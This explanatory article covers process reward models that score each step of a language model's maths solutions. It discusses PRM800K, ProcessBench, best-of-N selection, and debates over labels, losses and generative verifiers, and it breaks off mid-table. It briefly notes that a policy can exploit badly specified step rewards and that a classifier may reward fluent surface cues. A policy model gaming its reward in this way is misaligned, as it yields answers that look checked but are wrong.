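# Step classifiers as process reward models: design, training and generalization

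## What a step classifier is and how it is tested

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution written by a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, a language model usually writes out a chain of reasoning steps before it answers, and one wrong step can make the later ones wrong. Developers use PRM scores to find where a solution goes wrong, to choose among several solutions, and to train the model that writes them.

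The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy, or generator, and the model that scores them is called the reward model. The reward model is trained on labelled solutions. Outcome supervision gives each solution one label, which records whether the final answer is right, and produces an outcome reward model (ORM). Process supervision labels every step and produces a process reward model (PRM).

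The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcome labels and step labels. Outcome labels are easy to get wherever a program can check the answer, but they are sparse and don't show which step caused a failure. Step labels give denser feedback, but they take more work to collect and are easier for a policy to exploit if developers specify them badly. Sparseness matters most on hard problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so labeling one more attempt "wrong" adds little information.

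The standard PRM is a step classifier. Developers take a pretrained language model, the backbone, and fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task) until it outputs, at the end of each step, a probability that the step is correct. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call this type discriminative and write the score of step *t* as

$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_1, \dots, s_t))$$

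*x* is the problem, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ are the steps so far, *f* is the network with learned weights θ, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. A step classifier writes no text, so it runs much faster than a generative PRM, which writes a critique of the step and then derives a score from it.

### One solution, from text to score

Alibaba's Qwen team publishes a worked example with one of its classifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. In the problem, Sue's neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos in her front yard on Friday. On Saturday they take back a third of them, paint those white and return them. On Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. The task is to find how many more pink flamingos than white ones there are. Sue has 30 pink and 6 white, so the correct answer is 24. The solution being tested has four steps and gives 30 as the answer.

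The software joins the problem and the four steps into one text, with a special marker token after each step. The network scores all four steps in a single forward pass, meaning it processes the text once. At each marker it produces two numbers, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", which the softmax formula converts into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of "correct" is the step's score. Other classifiers get this probability from the backbone's ordinary next-token prediction. Either way, the network processes the text from left to right, so the score at the third marker depends only on the problem and the first three steps.

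Qwen also ran the same solution through a later classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Step | What the solution does | PRM800K classifier | Later classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with 18 pink flamingos | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 2 | Takes away 6, leaving 12, then counts the 6 repainted birds as pink as well as white: 18 pink, 6 white | 0.233 | 0.190 |
| 3 | Adds 18 pink: 36 pink, 6 white | 0.680 | 0.977 |
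| 4 | Subtracts 6 from 36 and answers 30 | 0.941 | 1.000 |
| | Product of the four scores | 0.148 | 0.186 |

Both classifiers give their lowest score to step 2, where the mistake is. Steps 3 and 4 are harder to label because their arithmetic is correct but they start from a wrong total. Researchers disagree about whether to label such steps as wrong, label them as right or leave them out of the training data.

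To compare whole solutions, the four step scores must be combined into one, usually by multiplying them. Lightman and colleagues define the result as the probability that every step is correct. The product equals that probability exactly only if each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying slightly penalizes solutions with many steps, since every extra factor below 1 lowers the product. Taking the minimum instead (0.233 for the first classifier) avoids this. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the two methods gave results within a percentage point of each other.

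### Origins and the PRM800K dataset

Step scores grew out of work with outcome labels. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained models called verifiers to pick out good solutions. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict that label after every token of the solution. This verifier learned more slowly than one that made a single prediction at the end, but it eventually performed better and overfitted less. They reasoned that scoring unfinished solutions pushes the model towards the reasoning, while a single final prediction lets it memorise answers. At test time they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. With this method, a generator with 6 billion parameters (adjustable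 weights) slightly outperformed a fine-tuned one with 175 billion and no verifier. They also noticed that some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and are therefore labelled correct in the training set.

A year later, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision directly in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained both reward models to predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The ORM's target at every step was whether the final answer was right, while the PRM's was whether all steps so far were right, according to human annotators who marked the first major mistake. When the reward model chose among 96 samples per problem, the final-answer error was 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, although the human labels covered only 1,560 solutions. The ORM's step scores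 also agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, a result the team thought might be peculiar to GSM8K. Process feedback mattered more when they trained the policy. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the best result from rewarding only final answers was 12.4% with a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger backbone (GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning), harder problems and far more human labour. Their problems came from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and it remains the main public source of human step labels for mathematics. Annotators saw the final answer but no reference solution, and gave each step one of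 three labels:

- *neutral*, if the step is reasonable, correct, and contains only calculations that a reader can easily check;
- *positive*, if it meets that standard and also makes progress towards the solution;
- *negative*, in every other case.

The neutral label let the team postpone deciding how to treat steps that are valid but useless or subtly misleading. They eventually counted neutral steps as correct, and the Qwen team did the same when training the classifier in the flamingo example.

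About 95% of the labels in PRM800K come from solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the team's best PRM at the time. The team chose these solutions because each one is certain to contain a step that the PRM misjudged, so the dataset is far from a random sample of a policy's work. They retrained the PRM and repeated the selection over ten rounds, and annotators stopped labeling each solution at its first negative step. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly, although 73.1% of the individual steps are correct. All the solutions came from a single generator, which matters when applying a classifier trained on this data to other models' writing.

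The team put 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and held back the other 500 for testing. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500, the PRM picked one, and 78.2% of the picks had the right answer. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote among the sampled answers, while the PRM did clearly better than both, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Because the ORM had trained on different solutions, and about ten times as many, the team ran a second experiment with small models in which every reward model trained on the same solutions and only the type of label differed. Process supervision also did better there at every training set size, though the labels came from the large PRM rather than from people.

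Later work has surpassed the 78.2% without a reward model. In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a majority vote among eight samples from a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 87.1% on MATH.

### ProcessBench: finding the first wrong step

Researchers test step classifiers in two main ways. The more direct uses *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts have marked the first error. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions) and from MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 solutions each). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because these models break their text into paragraphs in very different ways, the team used another language model to redraw the step boundaries so that each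 step held one complete piece of reasoning.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and worked with reference solutions. Three of them examined each solution, and if they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded solutions that never reached this agreement, about 30% in all. Among the solutions it kept, the first three annotators all agreed on fewer than half of the faulty ones from Omni-MATH. The benchmark is therefore skewed towards errors that experts can agree on, and Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels on the olympiad problems may still be wrong.

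The task is to identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Asking only for the earliest error avoids having to judge the last two steps of the flamingo solution, whose correctness is debatable. A step classifier predicts that the first step scoring below a threshold, commonly 0.5, is the earliest error. If no step scores below the threshold, it predicts that the whole solution is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, both Qwen classifiers would correctly identify step 2 of the flamingo solution as the earliest error.

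The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. Take Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, which contains 207 solutions with an error and 193 without. The classifier located the first error in 53.1% of the faulty solutions (110 of them) and passed 95.3% of the correct ones (184). The harmonic mean is

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 53.1 \times 95.3}{53.1 + 95.3} = 68.2$$

An ordinary average would give 74.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, which prevents a classifier from scoring well by favoring one verdict. A classifier that never flags an error gets 100% on correct solutions, 0% on faulty ones, and an F1 of 0. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the measure as balancing sensitivity to errors against a tendency to flag correct reasoning.

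A classifier can fail on a faulty solution by missing the error (a false accept) or by flagging a correct step before it (a false alarm). Low accuracy on faulty solutions could therefore come from either kind of mistake. False alarms also lower accuracy on correct solutions.

Scores fall as the problems get harder. The same classifier's F1 drops from 68.2 on GSM8K to 62.6 on MATH, 50.7 on OlympiadBench and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. Papers usually quote the plain average of the four, here 56.5.

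*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a guess based on position alone can score at most 19.3% on faulty solutions from GSM8K, 18.9% on those from MATH and 22.5% on those from Omni-MATH, in samples of 200 from each. The PRM800K classifier scores far above this baseline on GSM8K, at 53.1%, but closer to it on Omni-MATH, at 29.8%. Some classifiers score below it. One that Zhang and colleagues trained on automatically generated labels found the first error in 13.3% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions and raised a false alarm on more than half of the correct ones.

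### Best-of-N: choosing a solution

The older test is best-of-N, which produced the 78.2% figure. The policy writes N solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. The result is the share of problems where that answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues used this test in 2021, and it is still in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports both ProcessBench and best-of-N results, with three policies and 500 MATH problems for best-of-N.

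The figure is easier to interpret alongside a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy of a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The ceiling is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is right, since a selection method can only choose among the answers the policy wrote. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks. The majority vote averaged 66.2% and the ceiling averaged 74.7%, so a reward model could add at most 8.5 points to the vote. On GSM8K the gap was 1.4 points. The result also depends on the policy and on N. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then declined, probably because larger samples contain more wrong solutions that happen to score highly.

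Best-of-N measures something people want, right answers, but it is a weak test of step scores because the checking program checks only the final answer. Suppose two of eight solutions reach the right answer, one by sound reasoning and one by luck. A reward model that scores solutions only by how plausible their final answers look gets full credit for choosing either. A reward model that correctly marks down the lucky solution gets no extra credit, and it gets the problem wrong if it then prefers a wrong solution whose error it missed.

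How much this matters depends on how common lucky solutions are, and the evidence conflicts. In ProcessBench, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues found the same rise with difficulty when people checked right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. By contrast, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on 500 MATH problems across all the models tested. But a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked those solutions against reference solutions, and it may have missed errors that a mathematician would mark. The studies also used different policies. The objection may matter little on easy problems, but on olympiad problems the only direct counts come from human experts, and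 those counts are high.

A model that judges only outcomes can do very well at best-of-N even if it is much worse than a step classifier at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues compared two reward models with 72 billion parameters, an ORM that gives a single score to a complete solution and a step classifier. In best-of-8, which checks only answers, the ORM averaged 68.9% and the step classifier 69.3%. On ProcessBench, which tests the ability to locate errors, their average F1 scores were 38.9 and 78.3, with the ORM given each solution one step at a time.

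The two tests can even rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. In another experiment, the same team trained 7-billion-parameter classifiers on labels from three sources: rollouts, a large language model that judged each step, and the human labels of PRM800K. To label a step with rollouts, a program samples continuations from it and checks how many reach the right answer.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8, average accuracy (%) | ProcessBench, average F1 |
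|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (public Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's own solutions) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The Math-Shepherd classifier comes last on both tests, and the other three rank in opposite orders on the two. All four score below the majority vote's 66.2% on best-of-8, so by that test alone, none of them would seem worth running and human labels would seem not worth collecting. But the scores of those three span only one point on best-of-8 and more than 16 on ProcessBench, so ProcessBench is a much more reliable basis for ranking them as judges of steps.

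## Three views of what limits a step classifier

The best step classifiers that the Qwen team published in January 2025 have an average F1 on ProcessBench of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining errors. Some blame the step labels in the training data. Others blame the loss, the formula that turns each label into a correction to the network's weights. A third group blames the design, because the network reads the solution once and cannot write out any working. The answer affects whether a team should spend money on annotation, a different training method or more computing each time the verifier runs.

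### The labels

Whether a step is correct depends on the problem and the steps before it, and a step classifier reads that text. If the design gives the network everything it needs, the quality of the training examples determines how good the classifier becomes. The work of Lightman and colleagues fits this view because they kept the classifier simple and put their effort into 800,000 human labels.

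Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team came to the same view after a failure. They first trained classifiers on a large set of rollout labels and tuned the training objective carefully, but these classifiers were much worse at finding errors than ones trained on human labels. They argue that rollout labels measure the wrong thing. A reward model should judge whether the current step is right, regardless of what happens later. A rollout label estimates the chance that the policy will go on to reach the right answer, which is the job of what the team calls a value model. Rollout labels can therefore be false when a strong policy recovers from a wrong step or a weak one fails after a right step.

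The best support for this view is that ProcessBench F1 ranged from 28.9 to 56.5 among the team's 7-billion-parameter classifiers that differed only in their training data. The score rose to 73.5 when the team kept only solutions on which rollouts and a language-model judge agreed where the error was. All of these models are plain classifiers, though, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a different loss or written reasoning would have added.

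### The training objective

In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) start from the standard loss, binary cross-entropy. For a solution with *H* steps it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\Big(c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big)$$

where *c*ᵢ is the label of step *i* (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and *p*ᵢ is the classifier's score for it. The network does read the earlier steps when it computes *p*ᵢ. But each term in the sum contains one score and one label, and no term compares two steps. The loss therefore carries no information about how the scores within a solution should relate to each other.

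Li and Li argue that the values of steps in a solution should follow a definite order. They define a step's value as the probability of reaching the correct final answer from there, and they assume an ideal policy that rarely makes errors and succeeds more often from a correct state than from a wrong one. Suppose this policy succeeds 90% of the time when its work so far is correct and 10% of the time when it contains an error, and has a 20% chance of making an error between steps 1 and 3. The value of a correct step 1 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If step 3 is also correct, its value is 0.9, because the policy no longer faces that risk. Values therefore rise along a run of correct steps and fall along a run of wrong ones, where each further step leaves one less chance to recover, and there is a wide gap between the two groups.

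Under this ordering, the flamingo solution's score should be high at step 1, drop sharply at step 2 and decline further after that. The PRM800K classifier's scores instead rose after the error. PRM800K has no labels past the first wrong step, so the cross-entropy loss had no targets there.

Li and Li trained a model to reproduce the ordering of steps, using a loss that compares them. The model chose among solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct for 500 MATH problems, and 51.4% of its choices were right, compared with 39.8% for a classification-based PRM. However, this best-of-N test suits the model particularly well, because it is trained to forecast whether the final answer will be correct. Zhang and colleagues would call it a value model. The two teams disagree about what a step score should mean, which has to be settled before choosing a loss.

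Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, make a different complaint about cross-entropy. Because most steps in PRM800K are correct, they argue, a loss that treats steps one at a time pushes the classifier towards accepting whatever looks plausible. They also argue that false accepts do more damage than false alarms. Their proof considers a reward model that only passes or fails solutions, used in best-of-N. Let *p* be the share of the policy's solutions that are right and α the share of wrong solutions that pass. If the model passes every right solution, then as N grows the accuracy of the chosen solution approaches

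$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With *p* = 0.5 and α = 0.3, accuracy can't rise above 77% however many solutions the policy writes. If the classifier instead fails some right solutions but passes no wrong ones, accuracy still approaches 100% but needs more samples. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train on pairs of right and wrong continuations of the same partial solution, pushing the right one's score above the wrong one's. The ceiling is strict only for a pass-or-fail classifier. A real classifier gives graded scores, so it can still rank a right solution above a wrong one that also clears the threshold.

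*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) offers evidence that both the objective and the labels limit a step classifier. Its method models the links between steps, and on ProcessBench it improved on a plain supervised classifier from the same experimental set-up by 9.2%. It also beat Qwen's classifier on the MATH portion, but Qwen's classifier had the best overall score because it had many more step labels.

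### The single pass

Checking a step can require repeating a calculation or picturing a shape. A step classifier has to do this within its network's fixed number of layers, so it gets the same amount of computation for an easy step as for a hard one. A generative PRM writes a critique before it scores, so it can write more when a step is hard. It can also write several critiques and combine their verdicts.

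An example in *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how a verifier uses written reasoning. In the solution being checked, the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block stays at 40 after a 1 × 1 × 1 cube is cut from its corner. The paper's verifier, ThinkPRM, recomputes the original area and gets 40. It then works through the geometry to check that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts this. A classifier has to reach the same verdict without writing down the intermediate results.

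Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM from models that already reasoned at length. Prompting such models without further training worked badly: a change of a few words in the instruction could move F1 by 3 to 4 points, and some critiques looped until they ran out of space. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 written checks removed most of these problems. Two other teams argue for written reasoning on further grounds:

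- She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, hold that direct scoring slows learning and can't tell anyone why a step is wrong. Their 7-billion-parameter model writes an analysis of each step and ends it with "yes" or "no".
- Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, object that a classifier wastes the backbone's ability to generate text and can't improve when given more computing time. Their model writes an analysis and a short Python program, runs the program, reads the output and then judges the step.

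The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that critics consider discriminative reward models in general prone to bias, and that generative ones generalize better to unfamiliar data.

All three methods need step labels. Each team had a larger or stronger model write example checks and kept only those whose verdicts matched a label. R-PRM and ThinkPRM used the human labels from PRM800K.

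### Classifiers compared with verifiers that write

The most quoted comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues, who are themselves in the labels camp. They compared their classifiers with o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, which they prompted to critique each solution. It averaged 87.9 on ProcessBench and beat their 7-billion-parameter classifier by 10.8 points on GSM8K and by 16.1 on Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems. The gap should be wider there if hard steps need more working. But writing a critique is not enough by itself. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary language model given the same task, scored 61.2, well below the 7-billion-parameter classifier.

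These models differ in more than whether they write an analysis. Zhao and colleagues controlled for the other differences by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 23,000 examples without the written analysis, to predict only "Yes" or "No" for each step. It scored 60.0. GenPRM scored 75.2 with one written check per step and 80.5 when it averaged eight. Most of the gain came from the analysis, not the code. With eight checks, a version trained on analysis alone scored 78.8, and one trained on code alone scored 69.6. The 60.0 probably understates what a classifier can do, because 23,000 examples are few for this design. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained on far more data, scored only 1.7 points below GenPRM with one check.

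Khalifa and colleagues trained a classifier from the same backbone as ThinkPRM on all 712,000 step labels they took from PRM800K, while ThinkPRM was trained on about 8,000. ThinkPRM still scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench.

R-PRM scored 70.4, compared with 56.5 for Qwen's classifier, which used the same backbone and the same human labels. (She and colleagues report 58.5 for the classifier, but the scores they list for the benchmark's four subsets average 56.5.) On the Omni-MATH subset, R-PRM located the first error in 55.5% of the faulty solutions and the classifier in 29.8%, but R-PRM passed only 65.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 86.1% for the classifier. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern on PRMBench, another benchmark of step-level errors. Qwen's later 7-billion-parameter classifier accepted 95% of the correct steps there and rejected 31% of the wrong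 ones. ThinkPRM accepted 83% and rejected 51%, and GenPRM accepted 52% and rejected 74%. False alarms therefore offset some of what R-PRM, ThinkPRM and GenPRM gain by catching more errors.

One careful experiment gives evidence against written reasoning. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once to output only a verdict for each step and once to explain each verdict as well. The verdict-only version scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 65.7 for the explaining version, and it also scored higher with four other ways of producing the labels. It isn't quite a step classifier, because it reads the whole solution before it lists its verdicts. The starting model may also matter, since Rahman and colleagues used an ordinary instruction-following model, whereas ThinkPRM and GenPRM were built from models that had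 already learned to reason at length. But the explaining version worked better as the reward for training a policy, which averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with that version and 44.1% with the verdict-only one.

The newest results favour verifiers that reason, but labels still matter. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. With no training as a verifier, it scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier. After reinforcement learning on PRM800K's human labels, it scored 83.0, which is 4.7 points above the 72-billion-parameter classifier. With the same amount of training on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, it scored only 74.9. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the difference to the test, since ProcessBench's short solutions resemble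 those in PRM800K and ProcessBench's annotators were more lenient about missing justifications. On Hard2Verify, a benchmark of difficult proofs, the Lean-trained model scored 72.8 and the PRM800K-trained model 63.1.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adds another argument against the classifier. A solver sometimes takes a detour that only later steps justify, and a model that reads just the steps so far may mark the detour as the first error. In the paper's tests, a verifier identified the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. The finished verifier, which also reads its own earlier verdicts, scores 75.8 with 14 billion parameters, still below the 72-billion-parameter classifier from January 2025.

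| Verifier | Text it writes for a solution of *n* steps | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/No model, 7B, 23,000 examples | None beyond the verdict | 60.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| R-PRM, 7B | 10*n* analyses | 70.4 | She and colleagues |
| Qwen classifier, 7B | None | 73.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GenPRM, 7B, one check per step | *n* checks with code | 75.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
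| GPRM, 14B | *n* analyses | 75.8 | Zhang, Jiao and colleagues |
| Qwen classifier, 72B | None | 78.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | One chain of reasoning | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| GenPRM, 7B, eight checks per step | 8*n* checks with code | 80.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | One chain of reasoning | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
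| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | One chain of reasoning | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| o1-mini, prompted | One critique | 87.9 | Zhang and colleagues |

Differences of a few points near the top of this table mean little, because the teams used different prompts and some of ProcessBench's labels on olympiad problems may be wrong. These differences are not good evidence that o1-mini checks mathematics better than the frontier models of 2026.

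### What the writing costs

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that scoring in a single forward pass takes considerably less compute than generating text one token at a time. ThinkPRM generates 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for each solution it checks. For a four-step solution, like the flamingo example, that comes to 250 to 1,250 tokens per step.

Checking each step repeatedly multiplies the computation. To choose among eight solutions of four steps each, a classifier makes eight forward passes. R-PRM writes 320 analyses at its default of ten per step, and GenPRM writes 256 at eight checks per step and runs a program for each. GPRM needs further computation when a search program uses it to choose the next step of an unfinished solution, because the policy must write the rest of the solution before GPRM can judge a candidate step.

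The computing used for GenPRM's checks could instead generate more solutions. Zhao and colleagues compared the two uses on problems from a 2023 mathematics competition and found that the checks were the better choice only with a large token budget. With a small budget, it was better to sample more solutions and take a majority vote.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, argue that trained reward models are tied to their training data and often fail in new domains. They instead use a general-purpose model, without further training, to score whole attempts at a task. On a benchmark of software tasks, their verifier picked the successful attempt out of a pair 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.4% with sixteen, a modest gain for sixteen times the computing.

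### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about the design choices in a step classifier. Khalifa and colleagues object that classifiers discard the backbone's next-token prediction, so they should expect a classifier that keeps it to do better. Someone who blames the labels should expect this change to the output layer to make little difference. Li and Li, and Agrawal and colleagues, want a loss that compares steps, while Zhang and colleagues accept cross-entropy. Which steps need labels depends partly on the choice of loss, because a full ranking needs labels for the steps after the first error, which Zhang and colleagues delete. Label noise matters under all three views, but only those who blame the labels expect cleaner data to close most of the gap.

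Class imbalance may need correcting in training, or it may only require a different threshold. Backbone size matters to the single-pass argument because a larger network does more computation in one pass. Qwen's classifier scored 4.8 points higher with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion. All three camps worry that a classifier that can't work through a step may learn to reward surface cues such as fluent wording instead. It is also unclear whether the scores remain reliable on solutions from other policies, on harder problems and in subjects outside mathematics.

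## Classification head or predicted token

A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers, the hidden state, based on that token and everything before it. In Qwen's 7-billion-parameter models, the list holds 3,584 numbers. A step classifier turns the hidden state at the end of a step into a probability. Some developers replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small new layer, the classification head. Others keep the original layer and train the model to predict a token that stands for "correct" or "incorrect". Khalifa and colleagues object that classifiers discard next-token prediction. This applies only to models with a head, so comparing the two designs is one way to test the objection.

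### From the hidden state to a score

The original layer, or vocabulary output, stores a vector of weights for each token in the model's vocabulary, which contains about 152,000 tokens in Qwen's models. The dot product of a token's weights and the hidden state is that token's logit, and the softmax converts all the logits into probabilities.

A classification head needs far fewer weights than the output layer that predicts a token. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) score the steps of models that call tools such as a search engine or a calculator. They use a single linear layer, which they read at a special token inserted after each step. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen use two linear layers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, describe a two-class head as the typical way to build a PRM.

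Developers who keep the vocabulary output differ mainly in which tokens they use as labels. Uesato and colleagues used the words "correct" and "incorrect", and Lightman and colleagues had the model predict a single token with one possible value for each of their three labels. *Supervised Training for PRMs*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit OpenR, describes ending each step with five newline characters and predicting "+" or "-" next, and converts the PRM800K and Math-Shepherd datasets to this format. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adds two new label tokens to the vocabulary for its classifier, PathFinder-PRM.

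Papers use the word "generative" inconsistently for PRMs. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, apply it to any PRM that learns to predict a label token, including Lightman and colleagues' classifier. Pala and colleagues list the models of RLHFlow, a group that publishes training code, as discriminative, although RLHFlow titled its own code an implementation of a generative PRM. A model that predicts one label token per step and writes no critique is a step classifier, even if its paper calls it generative.

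### Why the two designs are almost the same

Let *h* be the hidden state at the end of a step, and let *w*₊ and *w*₋ be the weight vectors of the "correct" and "incorrect" tokens. The softmax over those two tokens gives "correct" the probability

$$p = \frac{e^{w_+\cdot h}}{e^{w_+\cdot h}+e^{w_-\cdot h}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the top term gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_+-w_-)\cdot h}} = \sigma\big((w_+-w_-)\cdot h\big)$$

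Applying a softmax to the logits of the two label tokens gives a logistic classifier whose weight vector is the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors. If the logits are 2.0 and 0.6, the score is σ(1.4), or 0.80. Logits of 12.0 and 10.6 give the same score, because the score depends only on the difference between them.

A head with one linear layer computes σ(*u* · *h*) for some learned vector *u*, usually with a constant added. Setting *w*₊ to *u* and *w*₋ to zero turns the head into a predicted-token classifier, and the derivation above turns a predicted-token classifier into a head. Apart from the constant, the two designs can therefore express the same scoring rules. A head with two outputs, like the one in Qwen's released classifiers, reduces to one output in the same way.

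A two-layer head is more flexible than a single linear layer only if a nonlinear function sits between its layers, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Even then, the extra flexibility is small compared with that of the backbone, which has dozens of nonlinear layers that also change during fine-tuning.

### What still differs

A new classification head usually starts with random weights, whereas the vectors for "correct" and "incorrect" already carry meaning from pretraining, so their difference gives a rough verdict before any fine-tuning. Labels invented for the purpose lose most of this advantage because the model has not seen them in pretraining. Pala and colleagues added new tokens as labels, and *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used reserved tokens.

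**Full-vocabulary loss.** Standard language-model training compares the label token with every token in the vocabulary. Let *M* be the total probability that the model gives to the two label tokens, and *p* the two-token score from the formula above. For a correct step, the full-vocabulary loss is

$$-\log(M\,p) = -\log p - \log M$$

The first term is the loss of a two-class head. The second trains the model to produce a label rather than another token at the end of a step. Once *M* is close to 1, the two losses are nearly equal.

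The difference can still affect scoring. Suppose a lightly trained model gives "correct" a probability of 0.45 and "incorrect" 0.15, and spreads the other 0.40 over unrelated words. The raw probability of 0.45 is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the program flags the step as an error. Normalizing over the two labels gives a score of 0.75, and the step passes. OpenR normalizes this way, as do Ye and colleagues.

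A head can produce any number of outputs at the same position. Duan and colleagues put many two-class heads on one backbone to choose which solutions to label. The heads start from different random weights, and a penalty keeps each one near its starting point so that they stay different. The method requests labels for a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average confidence is below 0.95 or the heads' scores have a standard deviation above 0.005. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method used half the labels and matched the performance of training on the whole pool. Adding heads beyond about 32 brought little further benefit. By the equivalence above, 32 pairs of label tokens could replace the heads but would be awkward to manage.

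A model that keeps its vocabulary output can also be trained to write solutions. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) found that this improved verification on all its tasks, although too much of it did harm. A classification head does not strictly rule this out. Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 verifiers kept the language-modelling loss and computed their score from the vocabulary logits with only two extra parameters.

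Lightman and colleagues point out that a predicted-token PRM trains in a standard language-model pipeline without special changes. A classification head needs its own model code for both training and serving. A predicted-token classifier runs on ordinary serving software, but it can score all the steps in a single pass only if the server returns probabilities at positions within the input. If the server returns them only for newly generated tokens, the program must send one request per step.

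### Restricting the loss to step ends

A solution has many tokens and few steps, so most positions have no label. Training code handles this with a mask, a list that marks the positions the loss skips. One example is a two-step solution to the problem "What is 2 × 3 + 4?" that gets the second step wrong.

| Token the network reads | Target with a head | Target with a predicted token |
|---|---|---|
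| The problem's tokens | skip | skip |
| 2 | skip | skip |
| × | skip | skip |
| 3 | skip | skip |
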